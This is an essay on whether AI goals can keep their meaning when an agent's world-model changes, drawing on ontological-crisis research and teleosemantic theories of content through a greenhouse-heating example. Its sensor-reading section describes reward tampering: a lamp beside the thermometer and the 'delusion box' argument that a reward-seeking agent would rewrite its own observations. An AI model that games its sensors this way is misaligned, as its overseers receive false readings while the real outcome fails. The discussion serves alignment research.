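# Can AI goals be grounded in functional meaning rather than in the labels of one world-model?

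## How a goal can lose its meaning when an AI's picture of the world changes

In artificial intelligence, a goal is an inner state that steers a system towards some outcome. That outcome is the goal's content, or what the goal is about. Designers often write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The system, called an agent, then picks the action it expects to lead to the highest number. To do that it needs a set of possible outcomes, which it gets from its model of the world. Computer scientists call the things, properties and states in that model the agent's ontology. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what reality is fundamentally like, as Pärnpuu notes in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016). An agent's ontology is only what its model contains, and it can be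 wrong.

Suppose an agent discovers that its model of what exists in the world is wrong and adopts a better one. Its designers wrote the utility function for the old model, so under the new one the function may have no defined value, or several candidate values with no basis for choosing among them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis.

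One proposed remedy is to define a goal's content by function rather than by the labels of any single model. In one version, called teleosemantics, content depends on what an inner state was selected to do. In another, it depends on viability, meaning how the state helps a system stay in existence.

### The greenhouse

Suppose a grower installs a machine to keep a greenhouse warm so that the tomato plants survive the winter. The machine has a thermometer, a heater and a fan, and its world-model is eighteenth-century physics. In that model, heat is caloric, a weightless fluid that nothing can create or destroy and that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. The heater releases caloric, the glass leaks it, and the thermometer reading rises as caloric soaks into the bulb. The grower writes the goal in the same terms, with utility 1 when the greenhouse air holds more than a certain amount of caloric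 and 0 otherwise.

This works for months. Then the machine detects that a worn bearing in the fan gives off heat for as long as the fan turns, which no fixed stock of fluid could do. It switches to a better model, in which heat is the motion of molecules. The new model contains no caloric, so it is unclear what number the utility function should return.

After such a change, the goal may have no meaning at all. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around a house and whose utility function takes everyday objects as its inputs. A prankster upgrades the robot's world-model to particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't handle the new inputs. A crash is a fairly benign result. The greenhouse machine might instead find something in its new model that resembles caloric well enough, but several things do: temperature,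 which the thermometer tracked; thermal energy; and entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can observe from outside.

Physicists still argue about the last two. *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Reflexions'* (2025) identifies caloric with thermal energy and rejects a proposal to equate it with entropy. It argues that caloric is not entropy because an ideal heat engine uses up some caloric while conserving entropy, and heat passing from a hot body to a cold one conserves caloric while increasing entropy.

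The choice matters a great deal for the tomatoes. When the air in a greenhouse with open vents warms, some of it expands out through the vents. Pressure and volume stay the same, so the total thermal energy of the air inside also stays the same (for an ideal gas, which air very nearly is), because each molecule carries more energy but fewer molecules remain. The total entropy of the air inside falls. So if "caloric" now means temperature, the machine heats the greenhouse. If it means thermal energy, the machine has no reason to heat the greenhouse, and if it means entropy, the machine does better by letting the greenhouse get cold.

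Caloric is also a harder case than most in this literature because it never existed, whereas carbon atoms were still real after physicists found protons inside them. A commenter on Dai's post drew this distinction and thought things that don't exist were much harder to handle than things that are merely not fundamental. Pärnpuu treats goals about non-existent things as a separate category and gives the example of a machine that has to locate a sister its owner does not have. Dropping the goal seems right in that case, but it seems plainly wrong in the greenhouse, where the plants need warming whatever heat turns out to be.

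### Translating the old goal into the new model

De Blanc considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later replaces it. In his view, designers have two conflicting aims. They have to understand states to assign utilities to them by hand, which favours a simple ontology of their own making. But they also want a capable agent, and an agent that can't change its first ontology is not very capable. In his example, an agent taught classical physics has to keep a region of space at some temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum ontology that may not include atoms.

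*Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, considers a machine built to make as much diamond as possible. It argues that the machine's goal would probably lose its meaning long before the machine discovered new physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds it already knew about. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* accordingly distinguishes an unknown substrate (nobody knows what diamonds are ultimately made of) from an unknown representation (the designers know what diamonds are made of but cannot find them inside the agent's model).

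De Blanc's procedure works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent performs an action *x*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on *x* and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading whose probabilities depend on the new state. A table of transition probabilities $T^x$ for each action, plus one table $A$ of sensor probabilities, describes such a model completely.

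When an agent replaces its old ontology $O_0$ with a new one, $O_1$, its utility function $U$ still covers only the states of $O_0$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The agent can then use $U \circ \phi$, which translates a new state into old terms and applies the old utility function. The map is probabilistic, so it may match one new state to several old states, each with some probability. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

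Everything hangs on choosing $\phi$. De Blanc requires that the choice depend only on the structure of the two models, never on how anyone labels the states. If the models are the same apart from labels, $\phi$ should simply match them up, and if they are nearly the same it should nearly do so. He also introduces a second map $\phi^{-1}$ from old states to new ones (the notation is hopeful, since it need not be a true inverse). The idea is that each model should be able to stand in for the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old ontology, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for sensor readings as well. De Blanc therefore picks the pair of maps that minimises

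$$\sum_{x} D\left(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\right) + D\left(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\right) + \sum_{x} D\left(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\right) + D\left(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when they match. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices clash. The version above follows his description in words.)

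He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor is four squares long. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A hill-climbing search, which starts from random numbers and keeps changes that help, found a map that sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. The map splits the middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Under this map, the rightmost square gets utility 1 and the others get 0, which is the answer almost anyone would give.

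But a goal about the ends of the corridor is easy to translate, because each end has its own sensor reading. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give full utility to the fourth of the five squares and about half to the middle one. That may be what the programmer meant, but nothing in the corridor shows whether it is. De Blanc also describes the round trip between the two ontologies as close to lossless, which is fair for the four-square model. But when the five-square model is mapped to four squares and back, the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

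The search also found several local optima, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. Each optimum gives a different $\phi$, and so potentially a different goal. In jimrandomh's thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011), one commenter asked why the measure should be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, since swapping the two distributions changes its value. Another thought that the choice of ontology raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was premature. De Blanc had already conceded that his method was ad hoc and not computationally tractable for large ontologies, and he mainly hoped to get other people working on the problem.

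No improvement to the algorithm would remove all of the arbitrariness. Once the diamond-making machine knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. The old goal doesn't settle this. LessWrong compares the question to asking how much chimpanzees matter once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Deciding such a case adds to the goal, and a structural match between two models can't justify the addition.

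More recent mathematics shows when part of the translation is safe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with quite different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the two parts. If the first agent's variable can also be worked out from either part alone, it is guaranteed to be a function of whatever variable the second agent uses. Without further assumptions, no other kind of variable carries this guarantee, because the second agent might use either part itself as its hidden variable, and the first agent's variable would then have to be recoverable from that part.

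Temperature is their standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, distant chunks carry no further information about each other. So if the caloric model had a variable for how hot the air is, the molecular model can express it. This only partly helps in the greenhouse case. The theorem lets us translate variables between models, but the grower wrote a goal about an amount of fluid, and the theorem doesn't settle whether that goal was "really" about temperature.

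### Writing the goal in sensor readings

If changes of ontology cause the trouble, the grower could define the goal without an ontology, as a thermometer reading above 18 °C. The thermometer sends the same numbers whatever theory of heat the machine uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, similarly maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel.

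De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its surroundings. A signal is only a proxy for those changes, produced by an external system that the agent may tamper with. In the greenhouse, the agent could easily do this by putting a small lamp next to the thermometer bulb, which would keep the reading perfect all winter while the plants froze.

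*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out a more formal version of the worry, due to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and leaving it alone is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). The agent should therefore use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 0.91 when *r* is 0.9. Exploration can bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and that Ring and Orseau exempt agents that seek only knowledge. The conclusion still looks right for agents that seek reward.

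In Hibbard's remedy, the agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from that model. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief rather than by what he can see. An agent built this way gains nothing from fooling its own sensors. However, its designers must describe what they care about before the agent has learned the model that the description has to fit. Hibbard admits that the description may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He expects the approach to work for machines in the physical world because their designers know roughly what the world contains, but designers can be wrong about that, as the grower was about caloric.

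### Agents that never change their ontology

An ideal Bayesian agent cannot have an ontological crisis if all its hypotheses use the ontology its designers chose. It starts with a fixed set of hypotheses, each with a prior probability, and learns only by shifting probability between them, so its utility function always has a value under every hypothesis. On this view, de Blanc's problem comes from an odd design choice, and a properly built agent would never face it.

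AIXI-atomic, described on LessWrong, is such an agent. Its goal is to maximise diamond, counted as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and all its hypotheses are universes of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot adopt quantum physics, so the simplest hypothesis left is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the output to its webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe it believes lies outside that computer, and it is unclear what it would actually do. A greenhouse machine with only caloric hypotheses would similarly conclude that a vast hidden apparatus was pumping fluid around to imitate molecules.

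The objection is correct, then, for an agent whose hypotheses all share a single ontology, if that ontology is rich enough to mimic whatever the agent observes and the designers wrote the goal in it. The goal remains defined but no longer has much to do with diamonds or tomatoes. The objection does not apply to an agent that swaps one model for another, or to one that learns its own way of representing the world in a format that nobody fixed beforehand.

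De Blanc prefers to apply his method before the agent is switched on, giving it many ontologies and translating the utility function into all of them. This avoids a crisis while the agent is running, but the designers still have to make the same arbitrary choices. Dai suspects that people do something cruder, keeping their everyday ontology and using modern physics only where it helps. He doubts that this would work in a future with copied or merged minds. Letting the machine ask its designers in doubtful cases would help, but "designer" is also a concept in the old ontology and may lose its meaning too.

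### Three tests

A proposal for grounding a goal can fail in at least three separate ways, and each deserves its own test.

1. Determinacy: the grounding has to pick out one outcome. "Plenty of caloric" fails once temperature, thermal energy and entropy all have a claim to be what it meant.
2. Stability: it has to pick out the same outcome after the agent's concepts change. The LessWrong definition of the problem asks for this when it requires an agent to optimise "the same external facts" while its representation of the world shifts.
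3. Fidelity: the outcome has to be the one the designers wanted.

A goal that passes one test may still fail the others. The thermometer goal is determinate, and it is stable as long as nobody replaces the thermometer, but it lets the plants freeze. AIXI-atomic has a goal that never shifts but is useless to anyone who wants diamonds. De Blanc's procedure aims at stability, but it can leave the goal indeterminate when there are several local optima, and its result can only be as faithful as the original goal. A functional grounding has to do better than these on the same machine. It must identify the goal as warm air around the tomatoes, both while the machine's model contains caloric and after it no longer does.

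## How a history of selection gives an inner state its meaning

A child sees a plastic ice-cream cone outside a shop and thinks there is ice cream. The child is wrong, and any account of what inner states are about must allow for such mistakes. The simplest account, that a state is about whatever causes it, does not. The plastic cone caused this thought, and real ice cream caused similar thoughts on other days, so on this account the thought is about "real or plastic ice cream" and is therefore true. The same reasoning makes every apparent mistake true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes an "or" statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) credits the objection to Jerry Fodor and illustrates it with a small fox that someone takes for a cat.

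Correlation doesn't explain meaning any better. Fred Dretske, who built a theory of meaning on information, said that a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, given suitable background circumstances. By that definition, a state can't indicate something false. Requiring only a high correlation doesn't help much, because some states are wrong most of the time.

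According to teleosemantics, an inner state is in error when it fails to do what it is for. A stopped heart is still for pumping blood, even though it no longer does so. Similarly, a thought of ice cream triggered by plastic has failed at what such thoughts are for. This explanation works only if we can define "for" without mentioning a mind that has purposes, since the theory is meant to explain minds.

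### What makes an effect a function

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the difference lies in why hearts are there at all. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his formula. The function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
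2. X is there because it does Z.

Thumping is a consequence of having a heart, but nobody has a heart because hearts thump.

The formula excludes some real functions and admits some false ones. A diseased heart that can't pump does not have pumping among its consequences, so it seems to have lost that function, when we want to say that it is failing to perform it. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip lets the current flow and persists because it does. By the formula, the function of his grip would be to run electricity through him. Wright conceded this objection and later required the consequence to be a benefit, which for natural selection means an adaptive one.

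Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander rely on history instead. In Neander's 1991 definition, the function of a body part is whatever earlier parts of its type did that raised the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused selection of the genes behind it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, covers much more than body parts. In her rough version, an item has F as a "proper function" if it meets either of these conditions:

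- It is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, partly thanks to the features it copied from them, and it exists because they did F.
- It is the product of a device that has the function of bringing about F and that normally does so by making items like this one.

Millikan denies any overlap between Wright's analysis and hers, although these definitions can look like repairs to his. Wright's "because" concerns what X does now, and she complains that he never explains how a present fact could cause X to be there already. Her own "because" refers to ordinary cause and effect, as when this heart exists because earlier hearts pumped and their owners had offspring.

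A history of selection also explains malfunction. A diseased heart has the function of pumping because its ancestors pumped, even if it can't pump itself. Millikan's other example is a can opener that won't open a can no matter how you force it. Its resemblance to working can openers isn't what makes it a can opener. Driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a wholly new principle can still be a can opener even if it resembles nothing before it and doesn't work.

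We also can't define a function as what a thing would do in normal conditions unless we can say what "normal" means. Millikan uses the example of a mouse called Amos. If normal conditions are the average conditions for mice, then throwing every other mouse into outer space would change them, and Amos's main disposition under normal conditions would be to explode. If they are the best conditions for survival, they include the absence of cats. The sensible answer is something like the conditions in which the dispositions of past mice actually helped them survive, so this definition also depends on history.

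Theorists must also choose how far back to look. Some count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers are not for flying even though they descend from forelimbs that evolved for flight. Robert Cummins avoids history and defines a part's function as its contribution to what some larger system can do. Millikan replies that on this definition clouds, which have no purpose, arguably have the function of making rain in the water cycle.

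### Producers and consumers

For a state to have content, it must have a function and something must use it as a guide. A heart has a function but isn't about anything. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that hear them run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) uses Millikan's terms for this, calling the caller the producer of the signal and the listener its consumer. In Papineau's view, the listener's response fixes what the call means. Looking up helps a monkey survive only when an eagle is nearby, so the call that prompts it means "eagle".

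In his general recipe, a consumer has the function of achieving some end E, and it responds to a state R with behaviour B. R then represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. For the eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival, and C is the presence of an eagle. The recipe works equally well inside one animal, where the visual system produces a state and the system that controls movement is its consumer.

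Suppose that nervous monkeys give the eagle call mostly at clouds and low-flying aircraft. (Papineau doesn't claim that they do.) A monkey that misses an eagle can die, while looking up unnecessarily does it little harm, so selection could well favour monkeys that call readily. The call would then occur with clouds far more often than with eagles. It would still mean "eagle", because looking up at a cloud never benefited a monkey. Something can have a function that it almost never performs, as with sperm, most of which die without fertilising an egg.

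Critics object that evolution favours useful beliefs, and these may be false. A thirsty monkey might set off for a stream that has dried up and find a pool halfway there. Papineau answers that the monkey's thirst fulfilled its function by luck, while the belief failed to fulfil its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

Beliefs that help *because* they are false are harder for a selection-based account to explain. Perhaps most people overrate their own social standing, and this keeps them from giving up. Papineau says such a belief has two functions. It makes the person more enterprising, and it guides action towards whatever the person currently wants, but only the guiding function determines its content. This is a reasonable answer, but it means a history of selection does not settle content on its own, because we also have to know which of the selected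 effects counts.

Papineau's account stops an old regress. If a sentence has meaning because people interpret it, and interpreting it means having a thought, then that thought must get its meaning from something. Appealing to another thought raises the same question again. On Papineau's account, the consumer interprets a state by acting on it, so no further thought is needed.

### The frog and the fly

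A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Usually this is an insect, but it may be a speck of dirt. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the triggering state in the frog's visual system represents.

Millikan looks at the prey-catching system that uses the state. That system exists because it fed earlier frogs, which it did only when there was food where they snapped. So for her the state means "frog food here, now", and a frog that snaps at dirt has made a mistake. Neander looks at the visual system that produces the state. Frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So for her the state means "something small, dark and moving", and a frog that snaps at dirt has seen it correctly. On her account, a frog with brain damage that snaps at an experimenter's hand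 has misperceived the hand.

Papineau's answer is that the frog's state means "flying insect". But catching an insect does a frog no good unless it also swallows and digests it, so the state could equally mean "stomach filler" or "reproduction enhancer". To rule out these other meanings, Papineau borrows Neander's idea that each part has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. If the frog catches an insect and its stomach then fails, the prey-catching system has still done its job. Papineau had argued in 2003 that the frog's state had no determinate content, but he changed his mind when he saw that Neander's idea could give it one. Neander herself had used the idea to reach a different answer. Others, such as Daniel Dennett, see no harm in leaving the content of such simple states indeterminate.

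For machines with sensors, it also matters whether an inner state is supposed to indicate a distant condition or the nearer one through which the machine detects it. Dretske describes ocean bacteria that have to avoid oxygen and that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The bacteria have been misled if their magnets are supposed to indicate sediment with little oxygen, but not if the magnets are supposed to indicate local magnetic north. The greenhouse machine poses the same problem, because it can track the warmth of the air only by tracking the thermometer.

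Millikan's approach suggests that the frog's inner state is about the object it catches rather than the light on its retina, because the object feeds the frog and the light does not. But the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that light had to reach the frog's eye every time it caught something, so it is not clear that the history rules light out. Neander adds a rule that if an animal evolved to respond to one thing as a means of responding to another, its state is about the second thing. Frogs evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the state is about the object. This seems right, although some critics doubt that the rule fits the rest of her theory, and it does not settle whether the state is about frog food or small dark things.

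Selected functions determine content better than causes do, because they rule out clouds and plastic ice cream. But they don't pick out a single content without a further rule about which link in the causal chain counts, and the competing rules give different answers even for a frog.

### Selection without genes

No gene has spread because it gave people the concept of a toothpick. If only genetic selection conferred functions, teleosemantics could explain what a frog's inner states mean but almost nothing about human thought. Papineau describes three ways to avoid this problem.

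The second condition in Millikan's definition lets an item get its function from the device that made it. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been. The colour still has the function of matching the branch, because the mechanism behind it evolved to match whatever the chameleon sits on. A bee's dance can likewise point to nectar at a distance and in a direction that no bee has signalled before. Papineau thinks new combinations of old concepts get their meaning in the same way. His example is the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which he doubts anyone had before him.

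The concepts "table" and "toothpick" still need functions of their own, and learning may supply them. Learning keeps some responses and drops others, and a response it keeps has the function of producing the effect that got it kept. Parents also pass on habits and ways of thinking by imprinting and teaching, and ordinary natural selection can act on these as it does on genes.

Dretske gave conditioning a special role because of his bacteria example. He argued that if an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its internal state can't be about any fixed list of signs, so it must be about the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the animal dies and stops learning. If Dretske is right, a state could keep its content while the evidence for it changed, as a goal must to survive a change of sensors.

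All of these processes make copies of something, or at least use a mechanism that copying produced. Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that neither is necessary for something to have a function, and that differential retention is enough. This suits brains, where connections between neurons don't reproduce but some last while others disappear.

It also risks assigning functions to too many things. Hard boulders on a beach outlast soft ones, but it would be odd to conclude that their hardness is *for* resisting waves. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, requires the items to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. This would exclude boulders that merely lie on the same beach but might include connections that compete for a place in the brain. Several critics have attacked this appeal to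 populations. Whether training a neural network counts as selection in any of these senses is a further question.

### Demski's version and the regress of optimisers

Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), has a version of the theory in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately.

Demski arrived at it by way of a comparison that writers on alignment often use, in which a belief is a map and the world is the territory. A map means something only to a person who can read it, so the comparison relies on that person's beliefs, which are what it was supposed to explain. Demski wanted something more like a map that draws itself, whose meaning doesn't depend on a separate reader.

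His definition explains why the map is about the territory and not the reverse. One standard measure of how well a map $M$ fits a territory $T$ is their mutual information, which is how much we learn about one by looking at the other:

$$I(M;T) = \sum_{m,t} p(m,t)\,\log \frac{p(m,t)}{p(m)\,p(t)}$$

Here $p(m,t)$ is the probability that the map is in state $m$ and the territory is in state $t$, and $p(m)$ and $p(t)$ are the probabilities of each state on its own. Swapping $M$ and $T$ leaves the result unchanged, so by this measure the map and a street are equally about each other. The way they came to match breaks the symmetry, because a surveyor who finds a mismatch corrects the map, not the street.

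Commands and desires require the world to change to fit them. When a commenter raised this, Demski agreed that a full theory must cover both this direction of fit and the one for beliefs, and he expected beliefs to be easier to analyse. His current definition therefore doesn't cover goals, whose content depends on what they bring about.

On an alternative account that ignores history, a map is about whatever it fits best. This is close to de Blanc's method, which matches two models by their structure alone. Demski's counterexample is a blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London. Their picture of their surroundings may be detailed and entirely wrong, and London is not guaranteed to be the best overall fit. A best-fit rule also makes the meaning of each part of the map depend on all the others, whereas a single symbol can have its own history of optimisation.

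Another reader thought that Demski's definition depends heavily on the word "reflect", and this seems fair. Millikan and Papineau explain accuracy in terms of what a consumer needs to succeed. Demski's definition takes accuracy for granted, so it works better as a summary of their theory than as a replacement for it. It also has the awkward implication that if an agent chooses its words purely for their effects, those words mean nothing, because the agent never optimises them for accuracy. Demski replies that accuracy can be a stable subgoal even for such an agent.

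The most serious objection in that discussion was that explaining a concept through its optimisers leads to a regress. To find out what "thermodynamics" refers to, we would have to study the people who shaped the concept and what they were trying to do. But their aims also involve concepts that other people shaped, and so on. Another participant replied that some optimisation needs no mind. A hammer is for driving nails because people made it for that, and people have purposes because of how they learned and evolved. Natural selection needs only copying, variation and unequal success, so the regress ends there.

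This answers the infinite regress objection, but the chain may still be very long, and the same participant granted that the whole history of life may be relevant to some questions. It also has to be clear what each step was optimising for. Papineau distinguishes original meaning from the borrowed meaning of codes and computer languages, which comes from their designers. A utility function that a grower typed in is like a code. Its content depends on what the grower meant by "caloric", and the grower's theory of heat was as mistaken as the machine's.

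### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an exact duplicate of himself that comes into being by accident. In the usual telling, lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules happen to form the duplicate, called Swampman. He walks off and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions require a history, the thing in his chest isn't for pumping blood and no state of his brain is about anything, so he has no beliefs, true or false. Davidson's own theory of content, which was historical but made no use of functions, also implies that Swampman has no beliefs.

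Many people find this very hard to accept. Millikan, who discusses a similar accidental double, accepts it and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. She thinks intricate, well-adapted structure is a sign of function, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but that such signs can mislead. Neander adds that we infer a process of design or selection out of habit, because nothing so intricate arises in nature without one.

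Papineau gives a milder reply. He takes teleosemantics to be a discovery about what meaning consists of in the actual world, like the discovery of what water is made of, so he doesn't count imaginary cases as evidence against it. He allows that Swampman might have real beliefs, and that if one actually turned up, teleosemantics would be false. Millikan would say that such a double had no purposes even if it existed on some planet, so her case doesn't depend on how unlikely the double is.

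Papineau's reply is easier to believe, but it concedes a lot. Peter Schulte argues that if a being with no history could have beliefs even in principle, the theory fails in its aim of reducing belief to selection. The objection looks strong, and it gives defenders a reason to return to Millikan's blunter answer.

Consciousness makes it harder to accept the blunt answer that Swampman's inner states aren't about anything. If experience depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson. When he looks at a tomato, it seems to him that something is red, and that state is about something. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the present state of the body. Neander and Papineau hold that a being could have experiences that are not about anything.

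Function and meaning can also be defined without reference to history. Bence Nanay proposes that a part has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who define meaning by what a system needs to stay in existence, also object to making meaning depend on the past. Papineau sees little to gain from dropping the history, since every real system that represents anything has a history of selection, and anyone who wants to understand how it works will ask what its parts evolved to do.

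Swampman would do exactly what Davidson would do, so a historical theory of content would not help someone who already knew a system's full physical state to predict its behaviour. The theory does, however, provide a standard for calling some of that behaviour a mistake. It also implies that two physically identical computers could have states with different contents. An ordinary copy would not be a Swampman, because it would inherit the original's history. But settling what a machine's states were about would require a record of how they came to be there, as well as an inspection of its hardware and software.

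## Which effect a goal is about

A frog's visual state and a monkey's eagle call describe the world, and they are wrong when the world doesn't match them. When the world doesn't match a goal, the goal is unmet rather than mistaken, as when the greenhouse machine tries to warm the air and the air stays cold.

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what somebody has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has to change the contents of the bag when it is a shopping list, but somebody has to correct the list when it is an inventory. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Millikan calls the inventory "descriptive" and the shopping list "directive".

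On her definition, a state is directive if it has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about the condition that would satisfy it. Desires therefore count as directive even if most are never satisfied, just as sperm have the function of fertilizing an egg even though most never do. Some simple signals are both descriptive and directive. For example, a hen's food call indicates where the food is and brings her chicks to eat it.

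### Shea's definition

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a more exact account, which he intends for simple unconscious states rather than for full beliefs and desires. It relies on what he calls a task function, which is an outcome that meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different external conditions.
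- Either the outcome's past effects help explain why the system still produces it, or somebody designed the system to produce it. The past effects can work through natural selection, through learning from feedback or, in organisms, by keeping the individual alive.

An inner state R directs the system to produce a condition C if R's producing C helps explain how the system performs its task functions. R describes C if the explanation depends on C holding when R occurs, and not on R having produced C. In both cases the explanation must be "unmediated", meaning that R's connection with C can't matter only because C goes along with something else that matters. As a rough check, a directive state is pointless if its condition already holds, while a descriptive state is useful only if its condition holds or soon will.

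Shea illustrates this with a toy machine similar to a thermostat. It rolls along a line, and an inner register *r* tracks its position. A fixed level *t* corresponds to the place where it should stop. The machine computes the difference, *δ* = *t* − *r*, and uses it to drive its wheels until *δ* reaches zero. Replacing position with temperature and the wheels with a heater gives the greenhouse machine. Its register *r* describes the air temperature, its signal directs the heater, and the obvious candidate for its goal is the control state that contains *t*.

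Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that a theory like Millikan's makes every representation directive. A state counts as a representation only if some other mechanism uses it to produce an effect, and that effect seems to be its directive content. The register that tracks temperature would then be a kind of goal too. Shea replies that many states can each prompt a wide range of behaviour, and that listing all of it, joined by "or", would explain nothing about why the system behaves as it does. This seems right for a machine that uses its temperature reading in many ways, but less convincing for a bare thermostat, whose reading only switches a heater.

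### Why desires might come before beliefs

Demski expected beliefs to be easier to analyse than desires, but Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, begins with desires. A desire can't be for everything it leads to, because it also has consequences that nobody wanted. Papineau's rule is that a desire is satisfied by the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. This is the effect for which evolution or individual learning favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type.

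Beliefs are explained after desires because a belief has no results of its own. The belief that there is food in the fridge leads a person to the fridge only if the person also wants something, such as food. The belief's purpose is to help satisfy whatever desires it combines with, and it is true if the condition that guarantees their satisfaction holds.

Papineau holds that desires get their content from their history of selection, because their connection to beliefs isn't enough to fix it. Suppose we left out biology and said only that a belief is true if acting on it would satisfy our desires, and that a desire is satisfied by whatever would result from acting on true beliefs. These are two versions of one principle, and Papineau compares relying on them to solving a single equation with two unknowns. The principle would still hold if we reinterpreted every thought about warmth, in beliefs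 and desires alike, as a thought about humidity, so it can't determine which interpretation is correct.

Papineau's account reverses the usual way of giving an AI a goal, in which the designer starts with a model of the world and writes the goal in its terms. If Papineau is right, a goal can get its content from outside the model, and part of the model's content depends on the system's goals.

New desires are a problem for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so no process can have selected the desire for its effects. Papineau could treat it as a new combination of old concepts, like the thought about tables and toothpicks, but he would still have to explain why some desires get their content as wholes and others get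 it from their parts. The objection matters more for a machine that takes instructions in sentences than for one with a single built-in goal.

### A chain with five links

Papineau's rule refers to *the* effect for which selection favoured a desire, but there is usually more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Neander, in which a gene alters the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture. As a result, it is better fed, healthier and has more offspring. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and none is a side effect like the thump of a heart.

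To give the greenhouse machine a similar history, suppose that nobody types in a goal. The grower buys a batch of machines whose control states are set at random. After each winter, the grower copies the control states of the machines that did well and wipes the others. In the end one control state remains, and it runs the heater whenever the thermometer reads less than 18 °C. It has these effects:

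1. The thermometer reads 18 °C.
2. The air is warm.
3. The tomato plants live.
4. The grower is satisfied.
5. The machine stays in service with the same control state.

The list runs from means to ends. Physically, warm air raises the thermometer reading, not the reverse, but the machine controls the air by controlling the reading. If the machine had regularly failed at any of the first four items, the grower would probably have wiped its control state.

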